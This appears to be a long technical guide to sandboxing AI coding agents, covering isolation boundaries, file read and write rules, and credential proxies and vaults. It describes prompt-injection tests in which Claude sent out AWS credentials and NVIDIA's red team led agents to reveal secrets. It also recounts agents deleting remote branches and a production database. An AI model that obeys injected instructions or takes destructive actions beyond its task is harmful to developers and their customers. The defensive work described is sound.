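| Read-only root file system | Prevents changes to the image's own files | Tampering with the tools that later commands will use |
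| All capabilities dropped | Removes every piece of root's power | Misuse of privileges that the task never needed |
| Image named by digest | Identifies the image by a fingerprint of its contents | Someone substituting another image under the same name |
| Limits of one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage | Caps what the pod can consume | A runaway command that starves its neighbors |
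| Scratch volume of 512 MiB at `/workspace` | Gives the agent a place to write that disappears with the pod | Files from one session reaching the next |

The cluster's configuration provides some of the protection. The sandbox runs in a namespace with no outgoing network access, where no account has permissions over the cluster. Kubernetes also refuses to start privileged pods or pods with host mounts there, so an operator can't add one of these dangerous settings as a quick fix. Podala Narasimha recommends creating a new sandbox for each session and starting a pool of them in advance to shorten the wait.

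A coding agent would soon run into these limits. It couldn't install system packages because the root file system is read-only, so the image has to contain every tool the project needs. It couldn't download libraries unless the operator opened a route through a proxy, which the paper suggests should require a person's approval. A large web project's dependencies alone can fill 512 MiB, and many builds need more than 1 GiB of memory. The operator could raise those two limits with little loss of security, because they protect other workloads' share of the server's resources rather than its secrets.

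The paper reports no measurements. Its evaluation reasons through four attacks without running them. In one, a script tries to read a token and then exploit the kernel. The script finds no token, gVisor or Kata separates it from the server's kernel, and it has no network access to fetch more code or send anything out. A flaw in gVisor or Kata could still let it reach the server's kernel.

### What isolation costs at start-up

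Wang and Zheng give startup times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and the similar tool firejail, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which makes Sandlock.

Only part of this comparison comes from a described experiment. The experiment timed a program that prints a line of text, run without a sandbox, in Sandlock, and in Docker running as root. Each result is the median of 20 runs on a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Docker took about 260 milliseconds, roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. The figures for bubblewrap, gVisor, Firecracker and rootless Docker have no stated method, so they are useful only as rough estimates.

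Suppose an agent runs 200 short commands while fixing a bug. The agent program can create a new sandbox for each command or keep one open for the whole session.

| Boundary | One start | 200 commands, new sandbox each time | 200 commands, one long-lived sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 1.2 s | 0.006 s |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | 6 s | 0.03 s |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 20 s | 0.1 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 40 s | 0.2 s |
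| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | 60 s | 0.3 s |

If an agent runs 200 commands that take 50 milliseconds each, the commands take 10 seconds in total, and starting a new rootless container for each one adds a minute. But the developer also waits for the model. If the model takes three seconds to choose each command, the session lasts about ten minutes even without the added minute. With a single long-lived sandbox, startup time is negligible for every boundary in the table, so speed is a weak reason to prefer a process sandbox to a microVM.

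Running each command in a new sandbox has a security advantage. In a long-lived sandbox, a malicious installation script can leave behind a changed file or a background process that could affect later commands. Separate sandboxes can also have different permissions. Wang and Zheng give the example of `npm install`, which needs the network, followed by tests that don't. In a shared sandbox, the tests would keep network access unless the sandbox could withdraw it partway through, as Sandlock can.

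Some boundaries also slow programs that are already running. In Wang and Zheng's test, the database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as it did unconfined, within the margin of error, and at about 76% of that speed in Docker. A busy database handles far more small network requests than a typical build, so a developer running tests would probably notice a smaller difference.

### Docker's case and Anthropic's

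Docker and Anthropic have argued for different boundaries, and each has a commercial interest in the one it recommends. Anthropic introduced its process sandbox in October 2025 to define which directories and network hosts an agent can reach, without the overhead of starting and managing a container. It argued that restricting network access also requires restricting file access, because otherwise a hijacked agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

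A month later, Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) objected that sandboxes of this kind confine only the agent process and not the whole environment it needs, so the agent keeps interrupting the work to ask for host access to install packages or run code. Docker also objected that these sandboxes behave differently on each operating system.

Codex's process sandbox also limits package managers and test runners, because every command the agent starts inherits its limits. But those programs are the host's own copies, so an installation that writes outside the workspace either fails or needs permission. In a container, the same installation changes only the container. Process sandboxes also depend on the platform. Codex uses a different mechanism on each of the three main operating systems, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox runs on Windows only through the Windows Subsystem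 for Linux.

Both companies want fewer prompts, for safety as well as convenience. Anthropic found that its users approved about 93% of permission requests, and that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. If a boundary removes the routine requests, users have fewer to read and may read each one more carefully.

Docker sells container tools and security controls for companies, so it gains if developers decide that an agent's built-in protection is inadequate. In November 2025 it described container isolation as the right fit for coding agents, though it already planned to change to microVMs. Docker (2026) announced that change for macOS and Windows on 30 January. By April it was arguing that containers alone could not cleanly give an agent the Docker environment it needs. It also wrote that microVMs involve no trade-off because they start fast enough that nobody has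 a reason to skip them, but it published no start-up times with that claim. Its point about existing tools is easier to check, since Firecracker runs only on Linux. Docker therefore wrote its own software for running microVMs on macOS, Windows and Linux.

Anthropic's documentation describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation and says that the agent's built-in sandbox alone is not sufficient for unattended runs. Anthropic acknowledges this limit fairly bluntly, even though it sells the agent and gains from a sandbox that comes with the product, needs little setup and lets people leave the agent working for longer.

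### Which agents have a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven systems. They used the versions available in July 2026, except for Claude Code, for which they had source code from March.

| Agent | Isolation | What else limits its commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Its own process sandbox on macOS, Linux and Windows | Policy rules, and a second model that can review requests |
| Gemini CLI | Its own sandbox on the same three systems | Four approval modes |
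| Claude Code | Process sandbox that the user has to turn on | Permission rules, and a classifier or prompts |
| OpenHands | Docker, the similar tool Apptainer, or a remote machine | Risk ratings for each action |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker and other environments | Limits on steps, time and cost |
| Hermes | Six interchangeable places to run commands; none of its own on the local machine | A list of forbidden commands that no setting turns off |
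| Mistral Vibe | None; optional separate copy of the project | Permission rules |
| OpenCode | None | Permission rules that allow most actions inside the project |
| Aider | None | Optional confirmation |
| Pi | None, by design | Extensions that the user adds |
| OpenClaw | None | Access scopes and approval gates |

Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each have a process sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Claude Code's is optional. The comparison gives no default for Gemini CLI, so its users should check whether the sandbox is on before relying on it. OpenClaw is different because it is a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents.

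Some entries look safer than they are. The separate copy in Mistral Vibe is a Git worktree, which keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's working files but doesn't stop a command from reading the home directory. Mini-SWE-Agent's row lists Docker, but Barbaste and colleagues elsewhere call it unsandboxed, presumably because Docker is optional. Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands when it runs in a container, unless the container has a host directory mounted. This exception makes sense because a mount can undo much of the container's protection.

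Project size does not explain why some agents lack isolation, since Hermes and OpenCode are among the larger systems in the study and neither has its own. Pi's developers defend leaving it out by arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That risk is real, but without a sandbox, Pi's built-in tools run with all of the user's permissions. Developers who use Pi, Aider or OpenCode have to isolate the agent themselves by running all of it in a container or a virtual machine.

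### Matching the boundary to the situation

A process sandbox is a reasonable choice for a trusted project on a laptop with the developer present. Its file and network rules can limit the damage from the agent's mistakes, injected instructions and overreach without a separate kernel. In Claude Code, the developer has to switch the sandbox on, and it covers only shell commands. A project that already has a development container can use that instead, if it does not mount the home directory or the Docker socket.

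An unknown repository needs stronger isolation because the agent may run a stranger's installation scripts, tests and perhaps Dockerfile within the first minute. A microVM or a hosted session is the better choice. It should hold a copy of the repository and no credentials, and the developer can delete it afterwards. If only a container is available, it should run without root on a patched runtime, and the agent should not build the repository's Dockerfile with the host's Docker service.

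During an unattended run, nobody is there to notice a strange command, so the boundary has to enclose the whole agent, including its file tools and MCP servers. Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, and publishes an example container whose firewall blocks every address not on an allowlist. Claude Code won't start as root on Linux or macOS with its permission prompts switched off, so it must run under an ordinary account inside the container. Anthropic also advises users of the sandbox runtime to review the writable paths after the run. These measures would not stop an agent from repeating the PocketOS deletion if the container held a production token and the allowlist included the hosting provider.

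Sharing a kernel is hardest to justify when one server hosts many customers. Customers can run whatever they like, one of them may be hostile, and a single escape exposes all the others. Each customer's session should have its own microVM or at least its own gVisor kernel, and the operator should never reuse a sandbox for another customer. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic runs code from claude.ai chat users in temporary gVisor containers on separate infrastructure and gives each Claude Code cloud session its own virtual machine.

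An operator on Kubernetes can get much of this from the cloud provider. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's service has a managed sandbox based on gVisor and that Microsoft's can run each pod in a Kata virtual machine. Amazon's service had no managed option in late 2026, so its operators have to install gVisor or Kata themselves and keep it patched.

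## Deciding which files the agent may read and write

After choosing a boundary, the developer has to decide which files the agent can reach from inside it. Reading and writing need separate rules because they cause harm in different ways. Writing to the wrong file can destroy work or change what other programs do later, while reading the wrong file does little harm until the contents go somewhere else.

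### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

When Claude Code's sandbox is on, shell commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added, except for some protected configuration files, according to Anthropic's documentation. They can read nearly the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. Permission prompts don't add much protection, because Claude Code runs commands it recognizes as read-only, such as `cat` and `grep`, without a prompt, although in auto mode a classifier may review them.

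Codex's defaults are similar. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write to the workspace and to temporary directories such as `/tmp`, but have no network access. Codex's developer notes in *linux sandbox* confirm that commands can also read the whole disk on Linux. A personal blog post, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), calls this combination of broad read access and narrow write access the common pattern for build servers.

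These defaults are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise, when it introduced the sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". The design in that post blocked Claude Code from changing files outside the working directory, but not from reading them.

The promise can still hold, but only because of the network limit. A hijacked command can read the SSH key file, but it can only send the key out through a proxy outside the sandbox, which blocks hosts that nobody has approved. The key is therefore safe only if no approved host will accept it, the developer doesn't approve a new host in a hurry, and no program outside the sandbox passes it on. Anthropic wrote in the post that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys.

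### Whether blocking reads can wait

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, lists three mandatory controls in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. They block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the workspace, and writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever those files are stored. The team also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not require it.

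NVIDIA prioritizes blocking writes over blocking reads because a single write can defeat the sandbox. The startup file `~/.zshrc` runs when the developer opens a new terminal, so a command that can edit it can run code outside the sandbox. An edited `~/.gitconfig` can redirect data to an attacker's server, and a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` can run in place of the real one. Reading a file does none of this, and blocking reads is more disruptive because a sandbox often needs files outside the workspace to reproduce the developer's working environment.

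This ranking relies on the network limit. In a February 2026 Anthropic test without effective limits, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the contents of `~/.aws/credentials` to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, either by blocking the connection or by keeping the file out of reach. Blocking the connection would have been enough, which is consistent with NVIDIA's ranking.

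NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, later work by the same red team, is less reassuring. It reports that network limits stopped the team from sending credentials out directly, but that the team could often get agents to reveal them in the chat. The team gradually set up errors that the agent could apparently explain only by showing a secret. Most of these agents answered messages from other people, so the attackers could read the replies. A coding agent in a terminal answers the developer using it, which makes this route less useful to an attacker. But the agent may also write commit messages, pull requests and tickets that strangers can read.

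NVIDIA is probably right that a developer with time for only one file rule should block writes outside the workspace. But its recommendation on reads combines two measures that take very different amounts of work. Denying access to a few credential directories takes minutes, disrupts few tasks and still protects those files if the network limit fails. Denying all reads outside the workspace takes much longer. Course slides from UT Austin suggest a similar compromise as "a defensible start", in which the agent may read anything except SSH keys and directories named `secrets`.

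### From the default to an allowlist

The default file policy limits writes and leaves reads open. A developer can tighten it by adding a denylist of credential paths. A blog post, *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (2026), gives a typical denylist for Codex. The list blocks access to `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.config/gh`, where GitHub's command-line tool keeps its token, and uses two patterns to hide environment files in the project.

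In Claude Code, an entry in the sandbox's `denyRead` list doesn't stop Claude's built-in Read tool. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes the assumption that the sandbox restricts everything Claude does as the most common mistake. A permission rule that denies the Read tool access to a path also stops sandboxed commands from reading it, because Claude Code copies the path into the sandbox's list, according to Anthropic's *settings reference*.

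The third stage is an allowlist, which lets commands read only the workspace and the files their tools need. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies access to the entire disk, reopens a minimal set of system folders such as `/usr/bin`, and keeps the workspace writable. In Claude Code, the developer can deny access to the home directory and reopen the project inside it. A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks reads of the home directory and other places that hold user files, without requiring a list of paths. It seems to leave ordinary system directories readable, so it is somewhat looser than OpenAI's example, but those directories seldom hold a developer's secrets.

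### When rules overlap

An allowlist usually needs overlapping rules, such as one that blocks the home directory and another that allows a project inside it. In both sandboxes, the more specific rule applies. A Codex profile can deny `~/Documents` and still allow writing to `~/Documents/codex`. If two Codex rules name the same path, a denial overrides write access, and write access overrides read access.

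For its file tools, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. So if a developer denies the Read tool access to the whole home directory and allows a project inside it, the tool can't read the project either. The `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting avoids this problem.

Some configuration mistakes are easy to notice because they block too much. For example, a dot in Claude Code's sandbox settings means the project root in the project's settings file, but `~/.claude` in the user's settings file. If a developer puts the allowlist in the user's file, the sandbox still blocks the project and the first command fails.

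Mistakes that give the agent too much access can go unnoticed. Codex ignores the permission profile, including its read denials, if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting or if the developer starts Codex with the `--sandbox` option. The blog post on build servers recommends that option, so someone who follows both blog posts would lose the denylist.

Claude Code combines the path lists from all its settings files, including the one in a repository. A stranger's repository could therefore add an exception that allows access to a directory inside a blocked home directory. Claude Code ignores a repository's exceptions when `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` is on, and certain administrator settings have the same effect.

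Software bugs can also weaken a correct policy. Before version 2.1.236, Claude Code on macOS allowed access to files that a pattern denied if a broader rule allowed the directory containing them. If a developer denied `~/**/.env` but allowed the project directory, commands could still read the project's `.env` file.

### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file that redirects programs to another path. Developers who keep their settings in one repository may replace `~/.aws` with a link into it. If a sandbox blocks only the link's name, the credentials stay readable at their real location. On macOS, Claude Code also blocks the real location for its own protected paths and for literal paths the developer lists, but Anthropic does not promise this for patterns. According to the notes in *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex on Linux keeps the rule under the name the developer wrote and applies it to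 the link's target.

A symbolic link inside the workspace can also point to a file outside it. A program that checks the link's own path before following it may approve a file it should have refused. Anthropic found that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, has to follow the link first and then check where it leads. This order matters most for tools that check paths themselves, since a process sandbox applies its limits when a command tries to open the actual file.

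### Patterns for environment files

Exact paths work for files that are always in the same place, such as `~/.aws/credentials`. Environment files can be anywhere in a project, so developers use patterns. The pattern `**/*.env` matches files at any depth whose names end in `.env`, such as `.env` and `staging.env`. It doesn't match `.env.local` or `.env.production`, so the Codex denylist also includes `**/.env.*`.

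Neither pattern matches files such as `.envrc`, `credentials.json` and `secrets.yml`. The documentation of *ai-jail*, a tool for sandboxing agents, lists the last two as examples of secrets that stay visible when the tool mounts the whole project. The second pattern also hides `.env.example`, a harmless file that the agent could use instead of `.env`. Renaming it `env.example` avoids this.

On Linux, Codex can also leave deeply nested files unhidden. It has to find the matching files before it starts the sandbox so that bubblewrap can hide them, and the developer can limit how many directory levels it searches. As an alternative to searching, OpenAI suggests writing a pattern for each level, such as `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env`. Those three cover `services/booking/.env` but not `services/booking/config/.env`, and a search limited to three levels should have the same gap. *Codex CLI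 Split Permissions* (2026), from the same blog, recommends an unlimited search for large repositories, even though the sandbox then starts more slowly.

If the search fails, Codex doesn't start the sandbox, so an error doesn't expose the files. A file that a command creates after the search would stay readable to that command, but the next command's search should find it.

Claude Code accepts wildcards in all its sandbox path lists on macOS but in fewer places on Linux. On Linux, a wildcard in a rule about editing files has no effect on sandboxed commands unless it is a final `/**`, so the developer has to list the individual paths or the directory that contains them.

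### Which of the seven secrets stay readable

The table applies each stage to the developer with the booking website. The denylist is the one from the Codex blog post, with the same paths and patterns for both agents. The allowlist keeps the denylist's two patterns for environment files. The tracker's configuration file is assumed to be in the home directory. "Hidden" means that a shell command can't read the secret.

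| Secret | Default | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server key | Readable, but encrypted | Hidden | Hidden |
| GitHub token | Readable | Hidden | Hidden |
| Cloud key | Readable | Hidden | Hidden |
| npm token | Readable | Readable | Hidden |
| Database password | Readable | Hidden | Hidden |
| Model API key | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Tracker token | Readable | Readable | Hidden |
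| **Still readable** | **7** | **3** | **1** |

The denylist misses the npm token and the tracker token because it doesn't list their files. The developer could add both paths, but would have to do the same for every new tool that stores a token. The allowlist hides both tokens by default, along with any forgotten copies elsewhere in the home directory.

The model API key stays readable because it is in an environment variable, which file rules don't affect. Both agents have a separate setting that removes variables from the commands they run, and turning it on would bring the last count to zero.

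A coding agent that can't read a server key may still be able to use it through the developer's SSH agent. On Linux, Claude Code blocks the SSH agent's socket only if the developer has installed an optional filter.

### What breaks at each stage

The default mostly breaks tools that write outside the workspace. Anthropic says it may break `npm`, `kubectl` and `terraform`, which a developer can fix by allowing one more directory. Docker's commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. The JavaScript test runner `jest` can hang unless the developer turns off its file-watching helper.

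The denylist breaks tools that depend on the hidden credentials. Git can't use the SSH key file to push, and GitHub's and Amazon's command-line tools can't log in. The agent doesn't need any of these to fix a failing test, and the developer can push the result. The environment-file patterns are more disruptive because the website loads `.env` when its tests start. If the developer removes the patterns to get the tests running, the database password becomes readable again and the counts rise to four for the denylist and two for the allowlist.

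The allowlist breaks any tool installed in the home directory. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, by the software company makandra, describes a policy that blocks the home directory and then reopens the parts its tools need. These are the project, another project, the directories of the tools that manage Ruby and Node.js versions, and the directory where the testing tool Playwright stores its browsers. The policy also lets commands write to a package manager's cache.

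Some of makandra's other exceptions remove much of the protection. The policy opens every Unix socket (a file through which local programs exchange data) so that tests can reach the database. This may also expose the SSH agent and, if Docker is installed, the Docker socket. The policy runs Git outside the sandbox so that the agent can merge and rebase, but Git can start other programs, which would also run outside it. The policy also reopens `~/.claude`, where saved sessions may contain secrets that earlier commands printed. Opening only the database's socket would be safer where the system allows it, and the developer could run the occasional merge by hand.

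### What a path rule cannot express

A path rule applies to every command in the sandbox. If the test runner can read `.env`, the agent can run another command that prints the file. A path rule therefore cannot give the test runner a password stored in `.env` while keeping it from the agent.

When tests need a database password, it is better to put one for a test database in `.env` and keep the live password out of the project. Claude Code can run particular commands outside the sandbox, but they then have all of the developer's access, and the agent can usually edit the tests they run. The `ai-jail` tool can show commands an empty file in place of the real `.env`, or make reading it fail with an error. An application that has default settings may start with an empty file, but neither option provides a working password.

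Path rules also can't block destructive edits while allowing good ones. A command that can write to a source file can fix a function or empty the file. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage the workspace folder even in Cowork, where a virtual machine hides the rest of the disk. Cowork can mount a folder so that Claude can write to it but not delete files. This would stop some accidents, though presumably not a command that overwrites a file with nothing. A developer can also make parts of the project read-only, such as the documentation or the database migrations, when the task shouldn't change them.

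### Undoing damage inside the workspace

Version control is the usual way to undo an agent's unwanted changes. OpenAI advises developers to put the agent on its own branch, start with no uncommitted changes, and commit often so they can undo the work in small steps. When a folder has no version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

Git can restore only what someone has committed, so it usually can't recover ignored files, which often include `.env`, local databases and uploaded images. Claude Code's checkpoints cover edits the model makes with its file tools, but not files that a shell command deletes.

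The project's history is also at risk because the `.git` directory is inside the workspace. Codex makes that directory read-only by default, so the agent can't damage old commits but needs approval to make new ones. Claude Code's sandbox protects the hooks and configuration in `.git` but leaves most of the rest writable, so a stray command could destroy the history along with the files.

A copy on GitHub protects against this only if the agent can't change that copy too. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case where an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction.

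A snapshot records a whole directory tree or disk volume at one moment, including the files Git ignores. Apple's APFS and the Linux file systems Btrfs and ZFS can create one almost instantly because the snapshot shares storage with the live files. When a file changes, the file system writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old version, a method called copy-on-write, so the snapshot takes up more space only as files change. A developer can take a snapshot before a long session and copy back whatever the agent damaged.

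The agent must not be able to delete the snapshot along with the files, as happened with PocketOS's backups. On a laptop, the snapshot should be outside the directories the agent can write to, and deleting it should require an administrator's password.

Another way to protect the original project is to give the agent a copy-on-write clone. On a file system that supports this, cloning a large project takes seconds and hardly any space. Containers can do something similar with an overlay, which combines a read-only layer holding the project with a second layer that collects the agent's changes. Both methods protect uncommitted work and the Git history, but the developer has to review the changes after each session and apply or discard them.

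Copying the project directory also copies `.env`. A fresh Git clone leaves out ignored files, including the `.env` that holds the password, but the tests then need another settings file. Under the default read policy, a command can still open the original `.env` by its full path, so the clone hides the password only if the developer also blocks reads outside the clone.

None of these methods can restore customer records that the agent deletes from the live database using the password in `.env`. Restoring them requires a separate database backup that the agent's credentials can't delete.

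## Letting the agent use credentials it cannot read

A path rule cannot let Git read a GitHub token without also letting the agent read it. So when the agent has to read a private issue or push a branch, a program outside the sandbox must hold the token and use it for the agent. Many tasks don't need a token, and for those the developer has simpler and safer options.

### Four ways to handle a credential

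The strongest measure is to leave the secret off the machine. The developer with the booking website could remove the npm token from the laptop and let a build server publish the library with its own token. The agent can't copy or use a token that isn't on the laptop, even if the file rules contain a mistake or the sandbox is off. This is less convenient, because a release that used to take one command now goes through another system. Copies of a secret tend to end up in several places, so the developer should revoke the old token as well as delete it.

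The next strongest option is to keep the secret on the machine but block the file and unset the environment variable. In Claude Code, the developer lists these files and variables in the `sandbox.credentials` setting. According to Anthropic, if an entry has the mode `deny`, sandboxed commands can't read the file, and Claude Code removes the variable before each command runs. A repository's settings can add denials but can't remove the developer's. Commands that run outside the sandbox can still reach the secret, and so can MCP servers. Inside the sandbox, every tool that logs in with the credential stops working.

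A service outside the sandbox can hold a credential and use it on the agent's behalf. The agent asks the service to push a branch or add a comment, and the service does so if its rules allow it. Someone has to write the service and its rules, and the agent can request only the actions that person foresaw.

A placeholder is the weakest of the four options, though much better than a token the agent can read. The agent's commands receive a dummy value, and a credential proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real one in requests to approved hosts. Existing tools need little change, but the agent can still do nearly anything the token permits at those hosts, and the proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic to find the dummy value.

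### One GitHub request through a credential proxy

Suppose the agent is working on a Linux laptop and needs to read a bug report in the website's private repository. The developer's token is in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. In Claude Code's settings, the developer has masked that variable and listed `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive the token. The agent runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool.

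1. Before the command starts, Claude Code replaces the value of `GH_TOKEN` with a placeholder, which is different in every session. `gh` puts it in the request's login header as it would a real token.
2. The command has no direct route to the internet. Claude Code has set variables that point web tools to its proxy, which runs on the laptop outside the sandbox, so `gh` sends the request there.
3. The proxy decrypts the request. Web traffic normally uses TLS, which encrypts it all the way from the tool to the server, and a proxy in between learns only the host's name. Here the proxy ends the tool's encrypted connection itself and can read the contents.
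4. The proxy checks the destination against two lists, one of hosts that commands may contact and one of hosts that may receive this token. `api.github.com` has to be on both.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub and forwards the request.
6. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request and returns the bug report, which the proxy passes back to `gh`.

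The transcript of this session contains the bug report and, at worst, the placeholder, which GitHub would reject if anyone copied and used it.

The developer has to turn on decryption separately, with a setting that Anthropic still labels experimental. If the developer forgets, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails without exposing the credential.

Leaving out a masked credential's own host list is riskier, because the proxy then inserts the real value in requests to every host that commands may contact. One of Anthropic's examples configures an npm token this way. That may be fine while the general list has two hosts, but if it later grows to fifteen, all fifteen can receive the token.

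The tool also has to accept the proxy in place of the real server, and some tools don't. Anthropic warns that `gh` and other programs written in Go may not accept it on macOS. One suggested fix is to run them outside the sandbox, but there `gh` has the developer's full access and stored login, which the proxy was meant to prevent.

### Masking files on Linux and macOS

Claude Code can also mask a credential in a file, but the result depends on the operating system. On Linux, and on Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, sandboxed commands read a copy of the file that contains a placeholder. Anthropic's example is `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, where `gh` keeps its token among other settings. The developer supplies a pattern that identifies the secret, so `gh` can still read the rest. Without a pattern, Claude Code replaces the whole file with one placeholder, which suits only a file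 that contains just a token.

On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file without making a copy, so `gh` can't log in with it. The same settings therefore give different results on a Mac than on other systems, and Mac users need to mask an environment variable instead.

The most dangerous case is a pattern that matches nothing, which could happen if an update to `gh` changed the layout of its settings file. By default, Claude Code on Linux then prints a warning, skips the entry and lets commands read the real file, because some credentials may legitimately be absent. If the developer expects the secret to be there, it is safer to change the setting so that Claude Code blocks the file when the pattern fails. On macOS, Claude Code already blocks the file unless the developer has turned off file isolation.

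Claude Code can't safely mask directories, paths with wildcards, files larger than 8 MiB or files that aren't plain text, so it blocks them. To test a mask, the developer can ask Claude to print the file in a sandboxed command and see whether the placeholder appears.

Neither a mask nor a `denyRead` entry stops Claude's built-in Read tool. A permission rule does stop it, but would presumably override the mask inside the sandbox. Keeping the credential in an environment variable avoids this conflict, but the developer should not set the variable in a shell startup file that the agent can read. A password manager could supply the value when the agent starts.

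Replacing a placeholder with the real secret doesn't work for some services. Amazon's tools, for example, use the secret key to sign the contents of each request but never send the key, so the request contains no placeholder for it. Claude Code's proxy instead recognizes the placeholder for the key's identifier and signs the request again with the real key. The developer has to mask both the identifier and the secret, because the proxy can't recognize a request if only the secret is masked. The proxy can't recalculate the signatures on streaming uploads or presigned links, and by default it refuses to forward them.

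Most database programs ignore the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even to an allowed host. A placeholder therefore doesn't help with the password in the booking website's `.env` file, and a separate test database is still the better option.

### Checking the action as well as the host

Anthropic took a stricter approach to Git when it launched Claude Code on the web in October 2025. Each session runs in a cloud sandbox that contains neither the user's Git credentials nor any signing keys. Git logs in to a proxy using a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose. The proxy verifies that credential and checks what Git is trying to do, including whether it is pushing to the branch configured for the session. It attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub only after these checks.

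An injected instruction might lead the agent to push a change straight to `main`, the branch from which the booking website is deployed. If the token is masked, the proxy inserts the real one because the request goes to an approved host. GitHub then accepts the push because the developer is allowed to write to `main`, much as Tymshare's system accepted the compiler's write. Claude Code's Git proxy would refuse the push because it targets the wrong branch. Both approaches hide the token equally well, but only the Git proxy's check on the action prevents the damage.

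The Git proxy still lets the agent push any code to its own branch, so a person has to review the code before merging it. The proxy also works only for Git, which has few operations that matter here and branch names that are easy to check. A cloud provider's API has many more operations, and for some of them it is hard to tell from the request whether the operation is harmful.

A developer can partly limit what an agent does with a credential by setting rules for web requests. In Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product for coding agents, network rules can match a request's URL path as well as its host. A rule could allow requests about one repository's issues and refuse the rest. These rules take some care to write. When Docker made path matching case-insensitive in November 2026, it told users to review any rule that depended on case.

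### A test of credentials kept in a vault

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's version of this idea in September 2026. Their paper divides the theft or misuse of a credential into five stages. Someone puts a secret where the agent can see it, and copies of it spread. An injected instruction or an ordinary error then triggers its misuse, the token's permissions allow the harm, and finally the thief keeps using the token elsewhere. If the secret never reaches the agent, the first two stages can't happen. Hiding the token does not by itself prevent the last two, which depend on how much the token permits and how long it lasts.

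In Corvic's product, a vault holds each credential in a record called a connector, together with the one address it is for. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to that address, the platform adds the credential outside the sandbox.

The researchers ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Before each check, they wrote down the result a secure system should give. They also included requests that should succeed, because a sandbox with no network access would otherwise pass every test.

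| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Request to GitHub with no token in the code | Succeeded as a logged-in user |
| 20 environment variables | No credential found |
| 12 common locations for credential files | None existed |
| Three services that send back whatever they receive | No credential in the request |
| OpenAI's interface, with the GitHub connector attached | Refused for lack of a login |
| Two addresses where cloud servers can obtain a login | No answer within 6 seconds |

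All 16 security checks gave the expected result, but the request to FRED failed because the vault's record put the key in a header and FRED requires it in the web address. The researchers scored this separately as a configuration fault. The failure exposed nothing, but it weakens the experiment more than they acknowledge. They searched for credential files only in the FRED experiment, where no login ever worked, so a platform that had never loaded the key would also have passed the search.

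The GitHub result is more convincing because the same session showed both that the credential worked and that the code couldn't see it. But this is a small test that a vendor ran on its own product, with no repeated trials. The researchers did not test what happens when an approved server redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls the approved server. They searched for credentials by known formats, so they could have missed one in an unfamiliar format. They also list several properties they did not verify, including the vault's encryption and the separation between customers.

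The paper also scores eight threats before and after the vault is added, multiplying likelihood by impact. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, so the scores are useful mainly for comparison. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt falls from 25 to 4. The score for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, the highest that remains. Prompt injection is next, at 12.

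### What an unreadable token still permits

The vault did little about excessive permissions because hiding a token doesn't reduce what the agent can do with it. If a proxy had held PocketOS's hosting token and listed the hosting provider as an approved host, the agent's deletion request would still have succeeded.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service that runs agents' code in microVMs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws in a helper function that installs packages. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used the first to run commands inside the sandbox, where they could read temporary credentials without escaping the microVM. The harm an attacker could do depended on the permissions the customer had attached to the sandbox, and BeyondTrust advised attaching none when the code doesn't need Amazon's services.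 Amazon has fixed both flaws.

A developer can limit how long a token lasts and what it covers. The table compares four GitHub tokens, using illustrative numbers. It assumes the agent works for one hour and a thief copies the token halfway through its life. One repository-hour means the thief can reach one repository for one hour.

| Token | Repositories the agent can misuse | Time left for the thief | Repository-hours |
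|---|---|---|---|
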